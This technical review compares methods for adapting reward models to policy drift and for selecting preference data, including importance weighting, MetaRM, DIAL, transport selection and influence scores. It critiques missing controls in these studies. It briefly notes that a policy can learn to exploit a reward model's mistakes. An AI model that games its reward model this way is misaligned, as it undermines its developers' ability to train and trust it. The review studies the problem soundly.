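In theory, importance weighting should help most when a misspecified reward model scores responses unlike those in its training pairs. Ackermann and colleagues tested this case by letting a policy drift during training, then retraining its reward model on the original preference pairs, weighted to resemble the policy's new responses. The policies improved a lot, but the weights may have contributed little to the improvement.

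### Retraining the reward model as the policy drifts

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on example answers, have it write two responses to each prompt, and label the better one.
2. Train a reward model on these pairs.
3. Train the policy against the reward model until it has written 100,000 responses.
4. Calculate how much more or less likely the current policy is to write each of the original responses, and retrain the reward model on the original pairs with the resulting weights.
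5. Reset the value function (the part of the training algorithm that predicts scores), start penalising movement away from the current policy instead of the starting model, and return to step 3.

A run with three rounds therefore trains three reward models in turn, all on the same pairs.

A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs and later evaluated the policies. It always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, so its labels had none of the inconsistency of human ones. The reward models being trained were much smaller, so they were unlikely to match the gold model exactly.

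The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests from the AlpacaFarm dataset in at most 106 tokens. The table shows win rates, the percentage of responses that the gold reward model preferred to the dataset's reference answer. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 1.5B |
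|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| Weighted preference optimization | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| Reward Learning on Policy | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| Retraining, two rounds | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
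| Retraining, three rounds | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

On summaries with Pythia 1B, three rounds raised the win rate from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 73.6%. Both methods trained the policy on 300,000 responses, and the win rates are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points. All other results come from single runs. The largest gain, 28 points with Pythia 2.8B, is partly due to a poor result for standard reinforcement learning, which did worse there than DPO. On the chatbot task, the gains were only about three points.

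The improvement did not depend on one particular judge. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Extra rounds helped less and less. In a single run, the win rate was 71.7% after three rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for standard training. The policy's answers also became slightly less varied.

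A gold reward model's scores can still differ from people's judgments. In one Reddit post, the user was worried about a dog that had probably eaten chocolate. The gold model gave the human-written summary, which mentioned the fear that the dog would die, a score of −12.7. It gave a retrained policy's summary a higher score, −7.1, though that summary mentioned only the wrecked room and the father's lack of concern.

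### How much the weights contributed

The procedure changes several things at once. To separate their effects, Ackermann and colleagues applied only some of the changes when training Pythia 1B on summaries, with one run per variant.

| Variant | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting the value function only | 60.0% |
| Moving the penalty's reference point only | 67.5% |
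| Full procedure, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full procedure, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point alone gains 7.9 points. The full procedure gains 9.0 points after two rounds and 12.1 after three, which leaves 1.1 to 4.2 points for everything else, including the new reward models. A difference of 1.1 points could easily be chance, given how much the main results varied between runs. Weakening the penalty in standard training improved results, but not to the level of the full procedure, so moving the reference does more than weaken the penalty.

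Even the remaining points may not come from the weights, which were nearly uniform. With a flattening exponent of 0.001, a pair that has become e^100 times as likely gets a weight of 1.11. The main runs also capped relative weights at 10, so no weight could exceed 10^0.001 = 1.002. A pair that had become e^100 times less likely got a weight of about 0.90. On pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, a 10% difference in weight has about the same effect as a difference of 0.1 in the margin.

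The researchers justify the exponent on the grounds that it makes each weight roughly the geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. But for two chatbot answers with 212 tokens in total, a geometric mean would need an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005. On a logarithmic scale, their weights vary about one-fifth as much as that exponent would produce.

They also tried larger exponents, without the ceiling, in a separate set of two-round runs:

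| Exponent | Weight for a ratio of e^100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.35 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20.1 | 72.2% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | – | 64.4% |

If the weights caused the gain, stronger weights should change the win rate in some regular way. Instead, the win rate falls, recovers and falls again, which looks more like variation between runs. All four settings beat standard training, but all four also move the reference point and retrain the reward model.

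The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues are good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence for importance weighting. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes the obvious control, retraining the reward model with every weight equal to one. The two variants with only one change keep the first reward model throughout, so they don't test retraining either. Retraining might help even without weights, because a new reward model makes somewhat different mistakes, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old one's mistakes may lose that advantage. Ackermann and colleagues also cite work in which ensembles of reward models improved the final policy.

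The results on retraining frequency are also inconclusive. In theory, the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, but retraining it more often than every 100,000 responses gave worse policies. The researchers suspect this happened because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset. If so, the result is weak evidence about the weights.

Weighting worked better in a small experiment without language models. The policy chose a point on a square, and the true reward was a bumpy function of the point's position. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, far too simple to represent that function. When the reward model was retrained every 200,000 samples with unflattened weights, the policy came close to the best achievable reward within three rounds, while standard training stalled. The retrained reward model was also more accurate on the points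 that the policy now chose. The theory therefore works in two dimensions, where the old and new distributions overlap enough for the weights to remain usable, but responses of a hundred tokens are a much harder case.

### Other ways to follow the policy

Weighted preference optimization weights DPO's pairs using only the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues say it improves consistently on DPO, but in their results it scores 1.0 to 3.3 points higher than DPO in three columns and 0.3 to 3.1 points lower in three others. They ran it as a competitor to their own method, using the only version of the weights in its public code. The comparison with DPO also provides little evidence about reward models, because neither method trains one.

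Reward Learning on Policy (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) creates new preference pairs instead of weighting old ones. In the version that Ackermann and colleagues tested, the current policy generates ten answers to each prompt, and another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four answers, one of them becomes the preferred response and an answer from another group becomes the rejected one. The reward model then trains on these pairs.

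This method did worse than standard reinforcement learning in three of the four comparisons. On summaries with Pythia 1B, its win rate varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code and wrote their own, so the original implementation might do better. A more basic weakness is that the labels favour the answers the policy already tends to give. If seven of ten answers give the same dangerous advice to someone in a crisis, that advice becomes the preferred response. The new pairs match the policy's responses very well but contain no new human judgement.

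Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, use the policy's new responses without labelling them at all. They noticed that as training went on, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different answers to the same prompt. Their method tries to restore the differences. For k answers to one prompt, with scores r_1 to r_k, it measures the spread as:

spread = (2/k²) × Σ σ(|r_i − r_j|), summed over all pairs of answers

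Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives 0.55 when two scores are 0.2 apart and 0.88 when they are 2 apart. Each training step moves the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that increases the spread, then calculates the gradient of the ordinary loss on the original pairs there. It applies that gradient to the parameters from before the move.

To a first approximation, this adds one term to the ordinary loss, equal to the size of the initial move times the dot product of the loss gradient and the spread gradient. Training then favours parameters for which learning from the original pairs also separates the scores of the new responses. The calculation resembles the dot-product version of the influence score, but uses spread instead of accuracy on a target sample.

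A wide spread of scores is a questionable goal, however, because a reward model that confidently prefers the worse answer also produces one. Some of the narrowing may also be correct, since a policy's answers can become more alike as training continues. Dou and colleagues report that accuracy on the original validation pairs stayed about the same, but they do not report it for the policy's new responses, where the method should help.

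The policies improved over several rounds. Dou and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and compared each round's policy with the starting model on 100 prompts per task. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's wins on helpfulness rose from 39 in the first round to 73 in the third, then fell to 67 in the fourth. On summaries, wins rose from 51 to 78 over four rounds, then fell to 72 in the fifth. With only 100 prompts, these six-point declines could be chance.

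The best round also beat ordinary reinforcement learning, with 65 wins and 5 losses on helpfulness, 54 and 15 on harmlessness, and 62 and 31 on summaries. Human judges gave broadly similar results. But these comparisons are between the best of several rounds and the standard method, and no experiment tested repeated rounds without the spread term. Ackermann and colleagues gained almost eight points just by moving the penalty's reference point, so repeated rounds could explain much of the improvement here too.

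### Aligning the reward model's features

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which changes how the reward model represents the preference pairs without changing the pairs themselves. DIAL needs labelled pairs from one source and unlabelled text from the target. A small extra network estimates the optimal transport distance between the reward model's embeddings of the two. The reward model is trained to reduce that distance while still fitting the labelled pairs. If this succeeds, the part of the model that assigns scores receives similar embeddings for source and target text.

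The DIAL experiments covered four kinds of transfer and used a language model with two billion parameters. The last row of the table shows rank correlation with human essay scores, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Labelled source and unlabelled target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
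| Posts rewritten in formal English to the originals | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student essays to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the translation test, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. That test meets the covariate-shift condition by design, because each translated pair keeps the label of the English original. Real Korean users might have different preferences from English-speaking Reddit users, and unlabelled text could not reveal that. On essays, where the task changed, DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap to a model trained on target labels. A simpler method, which also trained the model to reproduce the preferred source responses, did slightly better, with a score of 0.562.

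Aligning the features can also remove a distinction that matters. Wu and Choudhury describe a model that must pick the odd one out from a list of foods. If the source lists contain fruit with one vegetable and the target lists contain vegetables with one fruit, the model can align the two by treating fruit as vegetables, and then it gets every target list wrong. Similarly, if the target contains rare cases, such as crisis conversations, that the source lacks, the easiest way to shrink the distance between source and target may be to represent a crisis like an ordinary request.

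One of their experiments tests DIAL on a safety task as the policy changes. The 227 prompts come from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless, such as how to kill a Python process. The policy should answer the harmless ones and refuse the rest. After each pass through the prompts, the researchers sampled the policy's latest responses and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to them. Over three runs, the policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than it did with a fixed reward model.

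This is encouraging, since both unnecessary refusals and dangerous answers count as errors. But the adapted reward model received extra training that the fixed one did not. No run gave the reward model the same amount of extra training on the original pairs alone, a control also missing from the experiments of Ackermann and colleagues and Dou and colleagues.

### Selecting text pairs for an image reward model

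Selection by transport has had a somewhat fairer test, because Wang and colleagues compared it with both random selection and using all the data. Their reward model, RoVRM, scores answers to questions about images. Preference data about images is scarce, so they trained the model first on text from UltraFeedback, then on examples with captions in place of images, and finally on preference data with real images. For each of the first two stages, they selected the examples whose gradients were closest to those of the next stage's data, keeping 20,000 text examples and 10,000 caption examples.

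The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. "Best of 8" means the reward model picked one of eight answers. LLaVA-Bench scores and MM-Instruct win rates measure helpfulness. The AMBER rate is the percentage of answers that mention something not in the image, so lower is better.

| Measure | Image pairs only | Random selection | All data | Transport selection |
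|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, best of 8 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-Bench, reinforcement learning | 72.8 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 78.3 |
| MM-Instruct, best of 8 | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| MM-Instruct, reinforcement learning | 51.1% | 54.4% | 53.7% | 58.7% |
| AMBER, best of 8 | 29.0% | 26.9% | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| AMBER, reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 24.3% | 32.2% | 23.4% |

Transport selection is best in every row, but for different reasons. On LLaVA-Bench with best of 8, cutting the data at random lowers the score by 3.4 points compared with using all of it. Choosing the examples by transport recovers that loss and adds 1.4 points. On AMBER with reinforcement learning, using all the data is worse than using no text or captions. Random selection lowers the hallucination rate by 7.9 points and transport lowers it by another 0.9, so about nine-tenths of the improvement comes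 from using less data. Without the random baseline, the whole improvement would have appeared to come from how the examples were chosen.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other policies, and transport selection produced lower hallucination rates and higher helpfulness scores than random selection each time. These repetitions are probably not independent, because the same reward models may have scored every policy's answers.

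It is less clear that transport itself is the reason. Ranking examples by cosine similarity, ordinary distance or a measure of divergence between distributions gave AMBER rates of 25.2%, 26.0% and 28.5% after reinforcement learning, all worse than random selection. Yet transport between two single points reduces to ordinary distance, so ranking by transport and ranking by distance should select the same examples. The code may have treated each gradient as a distribution over its components, or the difference may be chance. The paper also defines the score as the sum of the transport plan's entries, which is normally the total mass and so the same for every pair. The method as written therefore does not fully explain the result.

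The choice of pool also affected what the reward model learned. When Wang and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with 44,000 pairs that annotators had judged for helpfulness, the AMBER rate after reinforcement learning was 32.7%, worse than the 29.1% without any text data. They suggest that the focus on helpfulness left out other preferences. Although the selected pairs were the closest in that pool to the image data, helpfulness was still a poor substitute for accuracy.

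### Discarding labels that look wrong

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, ignores labels that are probably mistakes by using partial transport, which leaves the mass with the largest mismatch unmatched. The mismatch between a training label and one of the reward model's predictions is the squared distance between the embeddings of their texts plus the loss between the label and the prediction. A label that contradicts the predictions for similar texts matches poorly, so it tends to be excluded when less than 100% of the mass has to be matched.

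They tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. Each example was a single response labeled good or bad, not a preference pair. They flipped 20% of the training labels but none of the test labels, and trained a small network on embeddings from an existing reward model.

| Mean squared error | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
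| Best of 15 other methods for noisy labels | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Full transport | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The comparison with full transport shows that discarding labels helps when many of them are wrong. The best quota was close to the share of labels that the researchers had not flipped. The new reward models also produced somewhat safer policies. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share of safe answers to jailbreaks in the HarmBench safety test rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

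These tests cannot distinguish noise from a valid minority judgement, because the researchers created the noise themselves and counted every departure from the original label as an error. Suppose 1,000 nearly identical answers recommend a common painkiller, and 50 of them were given to people with a liver disease that makes it dangerous. Annotators correctly mark those 50 as bad. If the embedding barely reflects the disease, a quota of 95% removes those 50 labels. The method would have almost the same data if 50 labels had instead been flipped at random, in which case removing them would be correct.

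The safety results do not resolve this. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels recorded how severe the harm was, so harm was the subject of the whole dataset, not a rare exception. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels agree with the labels of similar examples more than wrong labels do. This assumption is most likely to fail for rare cases, because they have few similar examples and an embedding may place them among ordinary ones.

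The risk would be greater on datasets with more disagreement. To estimate the noise, Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability. It flagged 1% to 6% of the labels in the three datasets used to test SelectiveRM, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in a collection of Reddit preferences, neither of which was used in the tests. Their rule for setting the quota would leave out about 39% of HH-RLHF. Because that dataset mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, many of the flagged labels may reflect a different criterion rather than an error.

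Other apparent label errors may result from the data format. The 321,600 HH-RLHF examples are about twice the number of training pairs, so Cleanlab apparently judged each response separately. A mediocre answer can correctly be preferred to a bad one and rejected in favor of a good one, but one of those labels looks wrong when the answer is judged without the one it was compared with.

A better test would record who gave each label. Researchers could then check whether the discarded labels come mostly from one group, or ask specialists to recheck a sample of them. If specialists upheld most of the discarded labels in medical or crisis conversations, the method would be removing the examples most important for training a reward model on those conversations.

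### What each study matched

The studies differ in what they changed and in what they used as the target:

| Study | What changed | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues | Weights on the original pairs | The current policy's responses to dataset prompts |
| Reward Learning on Policy | New pairs with automatic labels | The current policy's responses to dataset prompts |
| Dou and colleagues | Emphasis among the original pairs | The current policy's unlabelled responses |
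| Wu and Choudhury | The reward model's features | Other public datasets, and the policy's responses in one experiment |
| Wang and colleagues | Which text and caption examples to use | The data for the next training stage |
| Pan and colleagues | Which labels to use | The labels in the training set itself |

None of these studies matched live user traffic. Dou and colleagues came closest to real use by fine-tuning their starting model on 52,000 conversations that ChatGPT users shared, but they did not use those conversations as a target for the reward model. Wu and Choudhury's Reddit posts are real questions, though people wrote them for other people, not an assistant.

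The experiments therefore mostly concern the policy's responses rather than the mix of prompts. The prompt mix would be easier to correct in one respect, because a ratio between the shares of coding questions in two datasets is far less extreme than a ratio between the probabilities of two long responses. A developer could test weights based on these shares by training three reward models on the same pool: one with the weights, one with equal weights and one on a random subset of the same effective size. Comparisons made by actual users would then show whether the match helped, provided the developer reported results for rare categories separately.

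## Experiments that select data by influence

Researchers test influence scores by removing or relabelling the pairs that look most harmful, retraining the model and checking whether it improves. Calculating the scores requires a target sample with preference labels, so the people who supply those labels help determine which training pairs count as harmful.

### Removing pairs that look harmful

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a reward model with one billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. To save computation, they gave the model only the summaries, not the posts. They drew 100 held-out pairs at random as the target sample and scored each training pair by its average influence on those 100. They then removed the worst-scoring pairs and retrained from the original language model.

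Removing the 10% of pairs with the worst influence scores raised accuracy by 1.5%, the best result among several cut-offs, but the gain was not statistically significant. Removing the pairs that ranked worst by gradient similarity, which is the influence score without the Hessian, did about as well as removing pairs at random. With 1,000 test pairs, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 60% is about plus or minus three points. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which compares ways of choosing pairs to label, trains its reward models with 50 random seeds.

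Removing helpful pairs had a much larger effect. The retrained model did no better than chance without the 30% of pairs ranked most helpful by gradient similarity, but was still about 56% accurate without the 30% ranked most helpful by influence.

Accuracy can drop to chance when the removed pairs mostly favour the same trait. Suppose 65 of every 100 pairs favour the more detailed summary and 35 favour the less detailed one. Removing 30 of the 65 leaves 35 on each side, so the model learns no preference about detail. Gradient similarity tends to select a block like this because it gives a high score to every pair that pushes the model in the target sample's main direction. The full influence score probably ranks a more varied set of pairs highest, because the Hessian reduces the weight of directions that the training data already determine well.

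Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest instead that helpful pairs lie in flat regions of the loss, where the Hessian makes little difference. If so, the two rankings should agree on the best pairs, but the researchers found that agreement on those pairs was barely above chance.

### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues deliberately introduced labelling errors so they would know which labels were wrong. They trained reward models with eight billion parameters on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more flattering answer, using language models to rate flattery.

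The target samples contained the opposite preferences. For length, the researchers used 2,629 held-out pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. For flattery, they used 171 pairs in which annotators preferred the less flattering answer.

They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random reversed pair ranks as more harmful than a random untouched pair, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Influence scores reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for flattery, while the best of four simpler scores reached 0.616 and 0.585. The influence scores also detected more reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false alarm rate.

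Even so, most of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. To catch 80% of the labels reversed for length, a developer would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only about 790 of those would be reversed. For flattery, the developer would have to flag about 7,800 pairs to catch 500. The scores are therefore better suited to choosing pairs for people to recheck than to deleting pairs automatically.

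Min and colleagues also tried such a recheck on the original labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels. In the length experiment, they disagreed with the original label for 47 of the suspect pairs and 13 of the random ones. In the flattery experiment, the figures were 55 and 33. This is good evidence that influence scores can find doubtful labels in real data. However, the four agreed with the original label for 38 of the 100 pairs most suspected of length bias, so deleting all 100 would have removed many sound judgements.

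### Whose preferences the target sample contains

The results depended heavily on the target sample. When Min and colleagues used the 3,492 held-out pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer answer, the AUC for length fell from 0.800 to 0.202, about as far below chance as it had been above. The reversed labels now looked helpful. Neither target sample was typical of the held-out data, in which annotators preferred the shorter answer 43% of the time. The full held-out set still detected the bias, but less well than the specially chosen pairs did.

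A target sample of 50 pairs was enough to detect either bias, but the sample had to resemble the training data. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter answer was better, the AUC for detecting length bias was only 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts come from ChatGPT conversations that users shared, whereas the training data, HH-RLHF, mostly contains simple questions and answers. This is a problem for developers who want to match deployment, because the target sample closer to real use was worse at finding the biased labels.

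The researchers then reversed the labels of the most suspect pairs and retrained the reward models. The table shows accuracy on pairs like those in the target sample, accuracy on pairs of the opposite kind, and the average of the two, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind.

| Experiment and training labels | Like the target sample | Opposite kind | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, with planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
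| Length, 9.84% most suspect reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Length, original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |
| Flattery, with planted errors | 55.6% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Flattery, 6.26% most suspect reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Flattery, original labels | 62.6% | 74.0% | 67.9% |

In the length experiment, relabelling mainly changed how much the model favoured short answers. With the original labels, the model chose the shorter answer 58.5% of the time when people preferred it and 58.2% of the time when they preferred the longer one, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about which answer was more helpful. Relabelling raised these figures to 64.1% and 61.9%, which counts as a large improvement on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and a loss on pairs where they preferred the longer one.

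The flattery experiment is more encouraging because combined accuracy on the two kinds rose by about six points. However, this improvement was on the same 171 pairs that guided the relabelling, so it may be partly overfitting.

A third experiment makes the role of the target sample explicit. It uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored answers for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Min and colleagues invented two labellers who weigh these scores differently. Alice, the "expert", uses weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, in that order. One of the five versions of Bob, the "non-expert", uses 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. Suppose one answer is a point more correct, another is a point more verbose, and they are otherwise equal. Alice prefers the first by 1.04 + 0.33 = 1.37, and this Bob prefers the second by 3 − 1.1 = 1.9. On average, the five versions of Bob agreed with Alice on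 73% of the training pairs.

Bob labels 8,218 training pairs, and Alice labels a target sample of 432. The researchers train a reward model on Bob's labels, measure each of his pairs' influence on the loss on Alice's sample, and split his pairs at the median influence. They then fit a linear rule that uses the four scores to separate the better half from the worse half, and use the rule's weights as Bob's new weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Two methods that compared Bob's pairs with Alice's by distance lowered both agreement and accuracy.

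Nothing in the calculation identifies Alice as the expert. Her weights are those HelpSteer2's developers found best for RewardBench, a public test of reward models. If Bob had labelled the target sample and Alice the training pairs, the same steps would have pushed her towards his preference for long, complex answers. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that whoever labels the target sample decides which values count as correct. It probably understates the difficulty, since real labellers may also disagree about how correct an answer is.

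The choice of judge matters less when the judges have similar preferences. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how much each of nine preference datasets contributes to a model, averaged over combinations of the other datasets. The values were broadly consistent across the three reward models used as judges. Those models may make the same errors, so their agreement does not establish that the values are right.

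### Why pairs of middling influence trained best

In experiments with DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs, Zhang and colleagues found that the highest-ranked pairs did not make the best training set. They trained two small language models on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and sorted the pairs into thirds by influence on a target sample of 3,000. In their scoring, high influence means that a pair looks helpful. They then continued training on one third at a time and tested on 300 other pairs.

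Only training on the middle third lowered the test loss steadily. Training on the lowest third made the model prefer the wrong answers on average. With the highest third, the average margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing, but the test loss fell and then rose. This can happen when a few margins become very large while others shrink. For example, two test pairs with margins of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If training changes the margins to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06.

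Zhang and colleagues conclude that selecting the highest-scoring pairs overfits the target sample, whose labels are imperfect. Their method, truncated influence, therefore discards both the highest- and lowest-scoring pairs. This seems to conflict with the summary experiment, in which removing the most helpful 30% of pairs ruined the reward model. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues continued from models that had already trained on all the pairs and learned much of what they could from the most helpful ones, whereas Fein and Aranguiz-Dias retrained from the beginning.

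Exact influence scores for the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a model with one billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a proxy, LossDiff-IRM, which took about five minutes and uses two quantities:

- **Loss difference:** the loss on a pair under the current model minus the loss under a second model trained on the target sample. A large difference means that learning from the target sample also helps with this pair.
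- **Implicit reward margin:** the gap between the DPO scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

The proxy keeps pairs that fall in the middle range of both. The main experiments used 48,908 training pairs and a target sample of 12,227. For DPO with Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval | Vicuna-Bench |
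|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 80.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 82.7% | 83.8% | 76.9% |
| 64% chosen by LossDiff-IRM | 84.0% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| The pairs LossDiff-IRM dropped | 64.3% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Across five models and two training methods, DPO and the similar SLiC, the proxy raised the win rate by an average of 13.58% in relative terms, or about nine percentage points, while using 50% to 64% of the training pairs. On UltraFeedback, selection with an ordinary reward model achieved 5.1 of the 6.4 points gained in the table. The method saves training time but not labelling costs, since it needs labels for every candidate pair and for the target sample.

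Selecting data with the proxy often beat training on all the data, even after the researchers flipped up to 40% of the target sample's labels. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding extreme pairs, regardless of what the target sample prefers. But random errors are a mild test, because flipping 40% of labels at random weakens the target sample's average direction by 80% without reversing it. In the earlier experiment, a consistent preference for longer answers did reverse it.

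Zhang and colleagues also argue that a pair can help one model and harm another. Their selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. This shows that the models rank pairs differently, but it does not directly test the effect of training different models on the same pair. GPT-4's choices lowered Qwen3 8B's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 62.1% to 52.2%, but this is weak evidence because the test has only 80 prompts.

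### Selection by preference margin

A simpler approach keeps the pairs with the largest preference margin, the gap between an existing model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. It needs no target sample, but the selection depends on the existing model's scores instead.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, applied this idea to reward models. They derived the error in estimating the Bradley-Terry loss from a limited sample and found that it is lower when the margins are larger and more consistent. In tests with three open models, filtering by margin improved both the reward models' accuracy and the policies trained with them.

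In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage in terms of label noise. Random errors in preferences make the fitted parameters too small. Pairs with large margins are less likely to be mislabeled, and selecting them also makes the fitted parameters larger, which offsets the shrinkage.

They combined margins from an external reward model with implicit margins from a small DPO model. Each margin becomes a probability that the label is right, and the probabilities combine as follows:

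combined = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 combine to 0.86, while 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, so a low margin from either model lowers a pair's rank. The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO with a three-billion-parameter model. Every row except the last uses 2,000 pairs.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
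| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Largest combined probability | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Neither margin was reliable alone. External margins did slightly worse than random selection on HH-RLHF, although a two-point difference on 400 test prompts could be chance. Implicit margins did much worse than random selection on the summaries. Combining the two margins worked consistently well, and subsets chosen with a small Llama model also worked for Mistral and Qwen models. Some pairs therefore seem to be useful for many models, even if Zhang and colleagues are right that the best selection differs from model to model.

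A large margin can also come from a very bad rejected answer, and such pairs teach a model to recognise terrible answers, not to choose between two reasonable ones. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum margin from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the preferred answers hardly changed, but the rejected answers' average fell from 3.70 to 0.92.

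Other researchers therefore keep the weaker preferences. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) does the opposite and selects the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins. *ToolRM* (2025), a reward model for AI systems that use software tools, trains on pairs sampled evenly from weak to strong preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps all the pairs and trains the reward model on the strength of each preference as well as its direction. When it measured strength by annotator agreement, it matched an ordinary reward model on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs.

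Margins also don't measure whether the pairs are relevant to deployment. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested this by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and evaluating them on UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF gave reasonably large margins, but their pairs had little connection to the test distribution, and models trained on them did worse than those trained on SHP, a collection of Reddit preferences. This supports matching the data to the target as well as filtering out noise.

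### Where a rare safety pair would rank

None of these experiments tracked rare safety pairs, but the formulas suggest how such pairs might be treated. Suppose a reward model scores answers by fullness and caution, and has learned a weight of 1.10 for fullness and zero for caution. In the ordinary pairs of the target sample, the preferred answer is one unit fuller and equally cautious. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.75, so each pair pushes the weights for fullness and caution by 0.25 × (1, 0). In a crisis pair, annotators preferred an answer that was one unit less full and one unit more cautious. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.25, so the pair pushes the weights by 0.75 × (−1, 1).

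The dot product, where a high score means a pair is helpful, gives an ordinary pair +0.0625 and the crisis pair −0.1875. The crisis pair would rank near the bottom, partly because the model gets it so wrong, and selecting either the top or the middle of the ranking would probably exclude it. Including crises in the target sample at their natural frequency would hardly help. They made up 0.05% of use in the earlier example, and the crisis pair's score becomes positive only when they make up more than one-seventh of the sample.

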